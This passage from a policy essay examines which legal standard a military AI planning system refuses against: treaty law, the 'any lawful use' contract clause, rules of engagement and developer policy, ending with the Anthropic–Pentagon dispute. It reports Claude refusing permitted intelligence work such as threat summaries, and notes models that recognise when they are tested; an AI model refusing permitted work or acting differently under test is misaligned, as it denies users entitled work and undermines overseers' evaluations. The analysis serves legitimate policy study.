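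The clause lets the department use a model for anything the law permits, from summarising drone video to planning the strike on the command post. The company gives up the right to object to a lawful use on the grounds that its own policy forbids it. The law already bars the department from unlawful uses, but the clause also puts them outside the contract, so a company that learns of one may be able to end the agreement.

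The "any lawful use" clause does not specify what a model should refuse. It governs the customer's purposes, while a model receives a request and whatever facts the operator supplies. Three different systems could all satisfy it: one that never refuses, one that refuses only orders like the denial of quarter, and one that refers every doubtful strike to a legal adviser. The clause also does not settle who decides what is lawful, or whether a request that complies with US statutes but breaches a treaty counts as lawful.

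The "any lawful use" clause affects the company's incentives, even though it does not mention refusals. A false refusal blocks a lawful use, so the department can complain that the company has not delivered what it sold. The department has no such complaint about a missed refusal, because nothing was blocked. A cautious company will therefore tend to reduce refusals.

The department can write contract terms that govern a model's outputs. Its October 2026 guidance on "unbiased" models gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a notice that an output appears to break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. Officials could draft a similar term for outputs that help someone commit a war crime.

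Two other parts of the memorandum affect what "lawful" will mean in practice. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test how a new model handles legal questions. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and he named testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. The department's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive the testing that the directive requires. A forbidden use could then become lawful a month later without a vote in Congress.

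The wording of the clause varies. Jacobin's *Trump's Latest AI Contract Clause Scraps Crucial Safeguards* (2026) reported on a March draft for the whole federal government that would have required vendors to make their AI available "for any lawful government purpose". Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) recounts that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, revised that draft in June and issued a final clause in September. The March draft is therefore evidence of what the administration wanted, not of what vendors must now sign. Hegseth used a slightly different test in a speech three days after his memorandum, when, according to LexBlog, he said the department would employ AI "within the laws governing the activities of the department".

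### OpenAI's contract, and which day's law applies

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, gives the fullest public example of such a clause. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In intelligence work, the handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and other named authorities. The system may not be used for domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit.

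Most of these limits depend on existing rules. If no law or policy requires human control of a weapon, the sentence on autonomous weapons does not forbid anything. The department's own Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not obviously the same as human control.

On 2 March, OpenAI added stronger wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including through personal information that the government buys. This closes much of the gap left by the Defense Intelligence Agency's reading of the 2018 ruling, and it is specific enough to encode as a rule. A system asked to combine purchased location data into a record of one American's movements could identify the problem from the request. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow surveillance that officials describe as incidental,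 and the protection does not cover foreigners abroad.

OpenAI says it also keeps full control of its safety filters and runs the system only in the cloud. Any refusal would therefore come from OpenAI's software. The published wording does not settle what happens if a filter blocks a request that the department considers lawful.

The company also claims that the contract locks in current law on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so that later changes cannot loosen it. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said that OpenAI meant "applicable law" to be the law on the day of signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, reply that the words do not do this. The two run a legal technology company, and their argument has three parts:

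- Courts judge whether a contract is lawful when the parties perform it. In 1871 a railroad gave a couple free passes for life, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that a later act of Congress had made the passes unenforceable.
- Governments cannot sign away their power to legislate. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes". On Howard and Versweyveld's reading, this meant the statutes in force at any later time.
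- Lawyers who want to fix the law at one date write a "freezing clause" that says so, and the published contract has none.

The third part is the strongest. The first two mostly concern laws that become stricter, while OpenAI's critics fear that the law will become looser. A customer can promise not to do something that the law allows, and keeping that promise takes no power away from Congress. *Winstar* also helps OpenAI a little, because the government was liable to the banks for damages after it changed the rules. But the wording has to contain the promise. The only dated rule in the published text is Directive 3000.09, in a sentence that Howard and Versweyveld read as a description of current policy. They are probably right that the general clause follows later changes in the law.

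Whether the clause fixes the law at the signing date or follows current law affects what a machine will refuse. If the department rescinded the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 next year, a system fixed to the signing date would still decline to control an untested weapon, while a system that follows current law would not have that reason to refuse. But fixing the date doesn't always protect people better. A system fixed to the law of June 2023 would lack the presumption of civilian status that the *Law of War Manual* added a month later. Models also tend towards a fixed date by default, since they learn the law as it stood in their training data. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) suggests letting the system consult a regularly updated legal database whenever it receives a request. Whoever maintains that database can then change what the machine refuses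 without modifying the model.

### Law-Following AI

The "any lawful use" clause restricts the customer, not the model. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should themselves refuse illegal actions, even when their principals order them. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal without this limit and would break the law whenever it expected its principal to gain.

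O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the threat of prison, a lawsuit or the loss of a career keeps human officials within the law, and that an AI agent faces none of these. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently harms the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because immunity rules often protect the government itself. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and would bar agents from some government jobs unless they demonstrably follow the law.

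O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can read statutes and cases in ordinary language, look up changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases, in reply to earlier writers who doubted that programmers could translate law into code. They think that requiring an agent to obey every law may be too burdensome, and that avoiding murder and following the Constitution matter much more than not jaywalking. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes its firmest claim about coercive powers at home, such as surveillance, policing and imprisonment. It suggests that Congress make proof of law-following a condition of funding.

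The difficult part for a military AI is deciding what the law requires. An agent that relied on its own reasoning might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer that the agent predict how a court would rule, ignoring improper influences such as bribery. Courts hear many cases about searches, so this could work for the Ohio phone. But they have usually declined to decide cases like the strike on day 100, so there the agent would have to fall back on its own view or the executive's.

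O'Keefe and colleagues see this problem and ask whether a law-following requirement would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that it would not, but they want an airtight case before Congress acts. Until someone settles the question, a law-following agent in the Pentagon might have to treat an OLC opinion as law, in which case it would have accepted OLC's definition of torture in 2002.

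The proposal also has a technical weakness. *The Law-Following AI Framework* warns that an agent trained on the letter of the law may respond to a prohibition by finding the most similar action that the wording does not cover. Training it on the purpose of the law would require the kind of contested moral judgement that law was supposed to replace.

### Five design decisions for an exported system

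Kolt and colleagues list five decisions a designer must make before an AI system can comply with legal rules: jurisdiction, areas of law, interpretive method, level of assurance and means of enforcement. Suppose a US company sells a planning system to the German army, which uses it with a brigade stationed in Lithuania. The servers are in the Netherlands. An officer asks the system to plan an anti-personnel minefield near the border. Lithuania has left the Ottawa Convention, which bans such mines, but Germany has not.

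The first decision is whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues mention several possible tests, and here they give different answers.

| Test for jurisdiction | State | Does the convention apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Where the system operates | Lithuania | No |
| Where the servers are | Netherlands | Yes |
| Where the developer is | United States | No |
| Who deploys and uses it | Germany | Yes |

The system should apply German law to this request because Germany's treaty duties follow its forces abroad. The location of the servers should not matter, since the company could move them overnight. Applying US law, the most tempting default because the developer's lawyers and engineers know it best, would lead the system to comply with a request it should refuse. If Washington classes the system as a defence article, however, US export law still restricts the purposes for which Germany may use it.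 Kolt and colleagues also ask who has the authority to choose the jurisdiction, and list legislators, courts, developers and users. For an exported weapon, the buying state should choose and record its choice in the contract. Otherwise an officer could change the system's answer by telling it that the mines belong to the Lithuanian army.

The German army would also want to limit which areas of law the system applies. The system would apply Germany's treaties, the constitutional limits on deployment and the criminal law of war, but it would not hold up a convoy because one truck exceeds the weight limit on a local road.

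Whether the system refuses can depend on how it interprets the treaty. The convention covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", so it does not cover a charge that a soldier sets off by remote control. Suppose the officer changes the request to a field of charges in which sensors raise an alarm when somebody approaches and a soldier has two seconds to press a button. A system that keeps to the text may plan the field because a soldier causes the explosion, while one that follows the purpose of the ban may refuse because nobody can identify a child in two seconds. German courts and military lawyers give weight to a treaty's purpose, so a model that a US company trained on strict textual methods would use the wrong method for this customer.

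The level of assurance is how sure Germany can be that the system will refuse. A formal guarantee is possible for simple things, such as a filter that blocks any plan containing a munition on a prohibited list. For requests in ordinary language, testing can give only a probability. If the system refuses all of 300 independent test requests for banned minefields, Germany can be 95 percent confident that the rate of missed refusals is below about 1 percent. Getting below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. These figures hold only if the system behaves in the field as it did in the tests, and Kolt and colleagues note that some models recognise when somebody is testing them.

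The last decision is whether to rely on technical measures or legal sanctions for enforcement. Germany can prosecute an officer who lays banned mines, regardless of what the software did. It could also log every refusal and have its own staff approve each update. Approving updates would also protect Germany from changes made by its supplier. If the company sent the same update to all its military customers, a new legal opinion in Washington could change what a German system refuses without Germany's approval.

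### Legitimacy, and who defines the check

The best argument for domestic law as the standard is democratic. Voters choose the legislators who pass statutes, judges give public reasons, and both can correct mistakes, while nobody elects an AI company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made this point when he objected to leaving the military's rules and policies in private hands, in a remark quoted in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). Kolt and colleagues, who have no stake in the dispute, also consider law more legitimate than the principles companies write for their models, though they treat the law as a minimum.

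This argument strongly supports statutes, constitutional rights and published judgments. It gives much less support to a secret opinion or a directive that the department can waive, since voters and courts may never see how officials used it. The word "lawful" in "any lawful use" covers all of these. The department, which is the customer under the contract, also writes many of the rules that determine whether its use is lawful.

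Defenders of executive authority argue that a government has to act before courts rule, and somebody has to say what the law means in the meantime. If a machine overrode the attorney general, that power would pass to its developer, or the interpretation would depend on whatever the model happened to learn in training. Courts are slow even in countries with stronger checks on the executive. In 2008 the German Constitutional Court held that the government should have asked parliament before sending crews on NATO surveillance flights over Turkey in 2003.

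Until now, an executive legal opinion has had to pass through many people, some of whom object. In late 2002 the Navy's general counsel, Alberto Mora, protested against harsh interrogation techniques that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had approved for Guantánamo, and Rumsfeld withdrew his approval in January 2003. But if the same standard governs every copy of an AI system, one new opinion can change how all of them act at once, without any of them objecting. O'Keefe and colleagues worry similarly that a single district judge could change the law for every AI agent, and they suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges hear such disputes first.

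A military could reduce this risk without letting the machine overrule the government. The system could record whether a request is lawful under a statute or judgment, or only under an executive opinion, and refer any request that rests only on an executive opinion to a named lawyer. In the torture case, that lawyer would have seen that the whole authorisation rested on one office's definition, but might still have approved it. Congress could also require the executive, as a condition of funding, to report every legal opinion that changes what these systems refuse.

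## Rules of engagement as the standard

A strike on the command post can comply with IHL and domestic law while the drone team still lacks permission under the rules of engagement (ROE) to carry it out. ROE can give a machine more precise instructions than a treaty or a statute, but the people who give the orders can also change the ROE more easily.

### What the rules contain and who issues them

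The United States starts from standing rules that cover its operations abroad. The Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy of the 2005 edition, which was still current in 2020. The Secretary of Defense approves these rules, and commanders adapt them to a mission with supplemental measures. Measures 001 to 099 cover actions that need the Secretary's approval, while measures 100 to 599 let commanders limit the use of force themselves. A commander who tightens rules the Secretary has approved must notify him.

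The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a menu of numbered rules, with blanks to fill in, for states that have no template of their own. Rule 31C, for example, lists 13 means of identifying a target, from eyesight to magnetic signature, and the drafter specifies which the force must use. A commander who needs wider authority requests it through the chain of command, and a higher authority replies with an authorisation. The higher authority can also retain a rule, which then stays dormant until a named commander activates it.

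The handbook and the American rules differ on what commanders may do when the rules don't mention an action. Under the handbook, commanders must assume they have no authority for it, except in self-defence. The American rules let a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a rule restricts it or requires higher approval for it. If the drone team's rules do not mention air-launched bombs, a machine with the handbook's default refuses to plan the strike, while one with the American default plans it. If an engineer encodes the wrong default, the machine will make errors in cases that the drafters did not foresee.

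In a coalition, each state approves the rules for its own forces and may add restrictions, known as national caveats. Some states do not let their troops use deadly force to defend property. Cole and colleagues recommend a matrix that shows each contingent's rules side by side. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) point out in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that militaries align their internal controls only as far as this brings a military advantage, so the differences are likely to last.

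### Why the rules are usually narrower than the law

Law, policy and military aims all shape ROE. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) gives examples of each. A UN Security Council resolution may limit the force a peace mission can use. A government may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion. A commander may withhold a weapon so that a potential opponent does not feel forced to defend itself.

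Policy and military aims can only remove options that the law allows, so ROE are usually stricter than the law. A commander may forbid any strike that would foreseeably harm civilians, or order that a target be disabled instead of destroyed. The strike on the command post, with nine civilians living below, could then break the ROE even if it was proportionate under IHL.

According to Cole and colleagues, rules of engagement (ROE) are lawful commands in some states and only guidance in others, so whether acting outside them also breaks the law depends on the state. Where they are commands, a machine that declines a request outside the ROE is enforcing a binding order. Where they are guidance, a refusal could block a lawful strike that the commander had good reason to order, so a warning or referral would be better.

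### The case for encoding them

Many ROE are easier to program than a treaty. IHL forbids "excessive" harm, while ROE can specify a numerical limit on civilian casualties, a boundary on a map and the rank of the officer who must approve. Staff write them for each mission and revise them as the threat changes. The chain of command also already has authority over them, so a machine that follows them does not impose a company's judgement on an elected government. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", an early design for software that can veto a robot's use of force, included ROE among its constraints for similar reasons.

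Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) goes further and proposes ROE as a framework for regulating the military use of AI in general. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that regulation must be holistic, specific, and concrete yet flexible. ROE already combine political, military and legal considerations, and drafters could add ethical limits. ROE can set different limits for an autonomous weapon and for software that manages health care. They also usually name who may change which limits during an operation.

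Under his proposal, ROE would set where and for which tasks operators may use an AI system, and whether human control is direct, shared or supervisory. The rules could require the system to flag unexpected events and the operator to report them to a superior. They could also state when a commander must seek legal advice, and whether an algorithm that has developed new features needs a new legal review.

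Most of these rules address the people who use the system. Only the flags and the pre-set instructions on which targets to engage would work inside the machine, by making it refer a decision or refuse. ROE also come too late to govern how a company trains a model years before the mission. Vestner expects ROE to implement international law and national policy, so his proposal supports encoding them alongside other standards.

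### One rule turned into conditions

Suppose the drone team receives this rule, based on the kinds of measures in the Sanremo handbook: "Forces may attack declared hostile forces inside the town. They must identify the target visually and by one other listed means. The force commander retains approval of any attack expected to kill or injure more than five civilians." An engineer could divide the rule into five conditions.

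| Condition | What the machine can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The target is inside the town | Coordinates against a boundary | Very little, if the coordinates are right |
| It belongs to a declared hostile force | The force's name against a list | Whether these people belong to that force |
| The team has identified it by two means | Two log entries, one of them visual | Whether the images really show a command post |
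| Expected civilian casualties are five or fewer | An estimate against the number five | The estimate itself |
| Above five, the force commander has approved | A signed message for this strike | Whether the commander should approve |

If the target is outside the town, the machine refuses. If the estimate is above five and there is no signed message, it refers the request to the force commander. If the log has only one means of identification, it holds the plan until the team supplies another.

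The threshold of five expected civilian casualties is ambiguous, because "expected" could mean the average outcome or the worst plausible one. Suppose the nine civilians below the command post are one family, who are at home together 40 percent of the time, and the bomb would kill or injure everyone inside. The average number of casualties is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, so the machine delivers the plan without referring it to the force commander, despite a 40 percent chance that the strike harms nine people. If the drafters meant the worst plausible outcome, the machine should have referred the request. The drafters also have to decide whether to add strikes together, because an operator could otherwise split one attack into two, each expected to harm four civilians.

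The estimate depends on people who know the town. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that Hegseth cut most of the staff who helped commanders understand civilian life in combat zones. The command responsible for the Middle East had warned in a memo that scaling back the programme would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The cuts would have made the estimates less reliable without changing the condition in the software that uses them.

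Positive identification has a similar weakness. On 28 February 2026, an American missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 168 civilians, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Dangers of Hegseth's “Warfighter” Ethos*, an opinion piece that relies partly on reporting by The New York Times. That reporting suggests outdated intelligence had misidentified the school as a target. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school connected to a naval base, but images from 2016 showed a wall between them, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*. A machine that compared the target with a 2013 image could have recorded a match. The rule would need another condition, such as an image less than 48 hours old, and somebody would still have to recognise a school in that image.

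### When the same authority writes the rules and gives the order

The main objection to using ROE as the only standard can be put in four steps:

1. A machine that checks only ROE refuses an order only if the order falls outside them.
2. Some authority can both give orders and change the ROE.
3. If that authority wants forces to carry out an unlawful order, it can first change the ROE to allow it.
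4. The order then falls within the ROE, so the machine complies.

The second step does not hold for most officers. In the Sanremo system, commanders can tighten the rules they receive but cannot authorise their forces to exceed them. A machine that checks ROE would therefore stop a battalion commander who ordered the drone team to skip the force commander's approval. In the United States, however, the Secretary of Defense both approves the standing rules and gives orders to the combatant commanders, so the check disappears at the level where an unlawful order could do the most harm.

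Hegseth has openly said he wants looser rules. He told generals and admirals that there would be "No more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement", and said that US forces were fighting Iran with "maximum authorities". A government may loosen its ROE as far as the law allows, so these remarks do not prove that he ordered anything unlawful. But if he cancelled the limit of five civilians, a machine that checked only ROE would no longer have a reason to refuse a strike that killed 50 people for a trivial gain.

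The sinking of the Iranian frigate *Dena* shows what such a machine could overlook even if the order to fire was lawful. In WBUR's *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?* (2026), the former Navy lawyer Mark Nevitt says the attack was probably planned in advance, with the decision held at the level of Hegseth and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. An enemy warship is normally a lawful target, but the Second Geneva Convention requires the parties to take all possible measures after an engagement to search for the shipwrecked. The United States sent no vessel to help. It is debatable how much the submarine could have done, but a machine that checked only ROE would not have flagged the duty to search unless those rules mentioned survivors.

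Defenders of ROE can reply that the ROE system forbids what the third step describes. The American standing rules require US forces to comply with the law of armed conflict and commanders to write ROE that comply with it. Cole and colleagues state that ROE must never permit targeting that breaches that law. Military lawyers help draft the rules, so an unlawful change has to get past people whose job is to notice it.

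This is a good reply when those lawyers see the change before it reaches the machine and can stop it. It fails if they can only advise. The *Operational Law Handbook* makes commanders ultimately responsible for ROE, so a commander can overrule a lawyer. The reply is also weaker if the authority chooses lawyers who will agree with it. Homeland Security News Wire criticises Hegseth for removing the top military lawyers and for ordering an overhaul of the military's legal offices in March 2026.

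Even when review is honest and independent, a strike can follow an approved rule and still be unlawful, because the lawyers who approved the rule have not seen every strike that will take place under it. A limit of five civilian deaths can be lawful, for example, but an attack expected to kill four civilians to destroy one parked motorcycle would satisfy the limit and probably still be disproportionate.

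The Sanremo handbook fills this gap with IHL. Only three of the 11 steps in its model checklist for an attack depend mainly on ROE and similar directives: whether the force has authority to attack, whether the target is on a no-strike or restricted list, and whether the directives permit collateral damage. Most of the others come from IHL, including the tests for military advantage, precautions and proportionality. A machine built only on ROE could omit these IHL steps unless the drafters had copied them into the rules.

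### Secrecy, changes and lost contact

Militaries generally classify the ROE for a real operation at the same level as the operation plan. A company's engineers may therefore be unable to test how their model applies them, and outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal was correct. Operators may not be able to tell either, since soldiers often carry only a card with a simplified version. If the model declines a strike under a rule the operator isn't cleared to read, it should refer the request to someone who is.

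The machine's refusals can also reveal the rules. An enemy who captured the drone team's terminal could request plans with different casualty estimates and find that the answer changes above five casualties. He could then put six civilians next to each command post. The military can reduce this risk by storing the rules separately from the model and erasing them if the team loses the terminal. Nobody can reliably erase one rule from a model's parameters, which is another reason not to train a model on ROE.

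ROE can change several times in the first days of an operation, and the *Operational Law Handbook* tells lawyers to make sure they get every new message immediately. The machine needs the same messages. If the force commander lowers the limit from five civilians to two after the team plans the strike but before it fires, the machine should check the plan again at release. It must also verify who sent each change, because a forged message could activate a retained rule.

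The American handbook expects ROE to guide forces when they cannot reach higher authority. This works for rules the machine already has, but not for approvals it has not yet received. If the drone team loses contact, the force commander cannot approve a strike expected to harm six civilians, and the machine should hold the request.

A ceasefire is a harder case if the machine has not received the order. One solution is to give every permission an expiry time, perhaps six hours, and keep prohibitions in force until someone lifts them. The force would miss the chance to make some lawful strikes whenever the enemy jammed its radios, which gives the enemy a reason to jam them. Shorter expiry times would block more of these strikes, so the commander should choose the period for each mission.

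### Self-defence

Under the American standing rules, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation" to defend their units. Supplemental measures for the mission do not limit this right. If the drone team comes under mortar fire and asks for a strike on the mortar, a machine following American rules should not hold back the plan for lack of the force commander's approval. In an armed conflict, IHL still applies to the strike.

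The right also covers "hostile intent", the threat of imminent force, and under the rules imminent does not necessarily mean immediate. A machine can detect a radar that has locked on to an aircraft, but it is much less able to tell whether a man watching a convoy and talking on a phone is about to set off a bomb. Cole and colleagues give examples of hostile intent but warn that no checklist can settle the question.

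An operator could use this uncertainty to avoid the mission's limits by calling a planned strike self-defence, and he might sincerely believe that it is. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) argues that imprecise definitions in the standing rules have led many soldiers to misunderstand when self-defence is the legal basis for force. The machine could ask which unit is in danger and from what, and give its plan without delay if the answer fits the sensor data. If the supposed threat is a building that the team has watched for three days, the machine should refer the request to a human, since there is probably time for a review.

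### Two allies and one system

Suppose American and Dutch teams share the planning system, and both see the man with the phone. The American rules may let a commander treat him as a threat. According to Gaston (2017), most European states base self-defence on domestic law and define it more narrowly, and in Afghanistan policy or tactical restrictions often made the wider rules on hostile intent unavailable. Gaston quotes a British soldier who thought this narrow view put troops' lives at greater risk. The system may therefore have to plan a strike for the Americans and decline the same request from the Dutch.

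Applying the stricter rule to everyone would be simpler, but it would take away authority that the American government has given its troops. Cole and colleagues advise states to negotiate instead of settling for the lowest common denominator. If the American and coalition rules on self-defence seem inconsistent, US forces keep following their own rules until their chain of command resolves the problem. The machine should therefore apply the rules of the requesting team's state and identify that state from a secure login, not from what the operator types.

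The system must check a joint strike against both countries' rules of engagement. If a Dutch drone finds a command post and an American aircraft bombs it, a Dutch national caveat may forbid the drone's crew from assisting an attack they would not be allowed to carry out themselves. The system would then have to withhold the Dutch video from the American plan, even though the Americans could lawfully strike using their own video.

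Secrecy makes this difficult, because both allies may be unwilling to load their full ROE into a shared machine. Each could keep its rules in a separate filter on its own servers and send back only an approval or a refusal. An American officer might then lose access to the Dutch video without learning which rule caused the refusal, so the filter's reply should also include the name of a Dutch officer he can call.

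## Developer policy as the standard

A planning system may decline to plan the strike on the command post because its developer does not allow that use, even if treaty, statute and ROE give no ground for refusing. Developer policy is the only one of the four standards that comes from outside the state. The developer may know things about its model that no military lawyer knows, but voters did not choose the developer and cannot remove it.

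### Three reasons for a limit

A developer may forbid a use because it is illegal, because the model is too unreliable for it, or because the developer thinks it is wrong even though it is legal. Developers often give these reasons together, but each justifies a different limit.

If a developer's reason for a limit is that the conduct is illegal, the limit should cover only what the law forbids. Suppose a developer bars its model from combining purchased location data because it believes the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant. If the Supreme Court rules otherwise, that reason no longer holds and the developer should remove the limit. Such a limit adds no new rule, but it means that the developer interprets the law as well as the customer, which is useful when the customer would otherwise judge the legality of its own conduct.

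A model's unreliability at a task justifies limiting only that version of the model, and only for that task. Suppose a model watches 1,000 people in the town, of whom 20 are fighters. It recognises 95 percent of the fighters and mistakes 2 percent of the civilians for fighters. It will flag 19 fighters and about 20 civilians, so a weapon that fired at everyone flagged would hit more civilians than fighters. A developer that knows these error rates has good reason to forbid the model from releasing weapons on its own, but much less reason to forbid it from drawing up a list for an analyst to check. If the next version mistakes only one civilian in 10,000 for a fighter, the reason for the ban on releasing weapons largely disappears. The developer should therefore name the version and the task, agree on an acceptable error rate, and drop the limit when independent tests show that a new version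 meets it.

A company's moral objection to a lawful use rests on its freedom to choose its work. The objection applies only to the company's own products, and the company has no say over how the customer uses anyone else's. Better test results do not resolve the objection, so it lasts until the company changes its mind, the contract ends or legislators ban the use. The customer may disagree in good faith, so the company should disclose the limit before anyone signs, rather than train it into the model unannounced.

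| Reason for the limit | What it should cover | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| The use is illegal | What the law forbids | A change in the law or a binding ruling |
| The model is too unreliable | One version doing one task | Tests that meet an agreed error rate |
| The use is wrong though legal | The company's own products | The company's decision, a statutory ban or the end of the contract |

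### From the July 2025 agreement to the March designations

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War shows what happens when the two sides do not separate these reasons. Most of its history is undisputed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts it in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing on emails, contracts and sworn statements.

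US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024, and from March 2025 they could use Claude Gov, a national security version. After 18 months of vetting, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lethal autonomous warfare here means letting Claude select and engage targets without a human.

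That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", the wording that Hegseth's January memorandum later made standard. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Between December and March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

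On weapons, Amodei argued mainly that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the task, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, which is closer to a moral objection. He also raised a reliability concern there, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Without an agreed error rate, an official could reasonably wonder whether a more accurate model would end the limit on weapons or whether the company would then fall back on its values.

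A military operation added to the distrust. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a conversation with one of the department's software suppliers. The district court's record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Before the designations, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

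At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier's products on security grounds. Alternatively, he might treat the company as indispensable rather than as a danger, and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on priority orders for national defence.

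Amodei refused in public on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

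Hegseth signed formal determinations under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it received the section 4713 notice on 4 March and the determination behind it on 19 March. Also on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The same week, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

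### What the contract forbade and what the model refused

The two limits were terms of a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means and could not see the department's prompts. Once a model was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. The drone team would have broken the usage policy by asking Claude Gov to choose and strike targets unaided, but the policy could not have stopped the model from complying.

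Claude also declined requests that the contract allowed. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the appellate record describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Summarizing an intercepted threat for an analyst involves neither autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance of Americans, so these look like false refusals, like those that cyber defenders met when their requests contained alarming words. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude also declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem.

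A false refusal calls for retraining and more tests, whereas a disagreement over contract terms calls for negotiation or a new supplier. The department complained about both, and a court's view of the risk depended partly on how closely it connected the two.

### The August ruling under section 3252

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco held the designation under section 3252 unlawful. Congress wrote that section to address the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read it as covering covert acts. In her view, openly insisting on contract terms does not make a company a potential saboteur, though it may make it a difficult supplier.

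The department's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael. He argued that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto" and that it could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Once Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government stopped defending the second claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin found no articulable basis for expecting this, and noted that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it.

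She also found procedural errors. Hegseth had to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time.

Lin also held that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and by denying it notice and a chance to respond. The government replied that it had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and acted only after Anthropic refused a contract term. This is a serious point, but the two limits had been in force for two years without raising a security concern. Michael's memo also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen.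 Lin left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere.

### The September ruling under section 4713

On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the department under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

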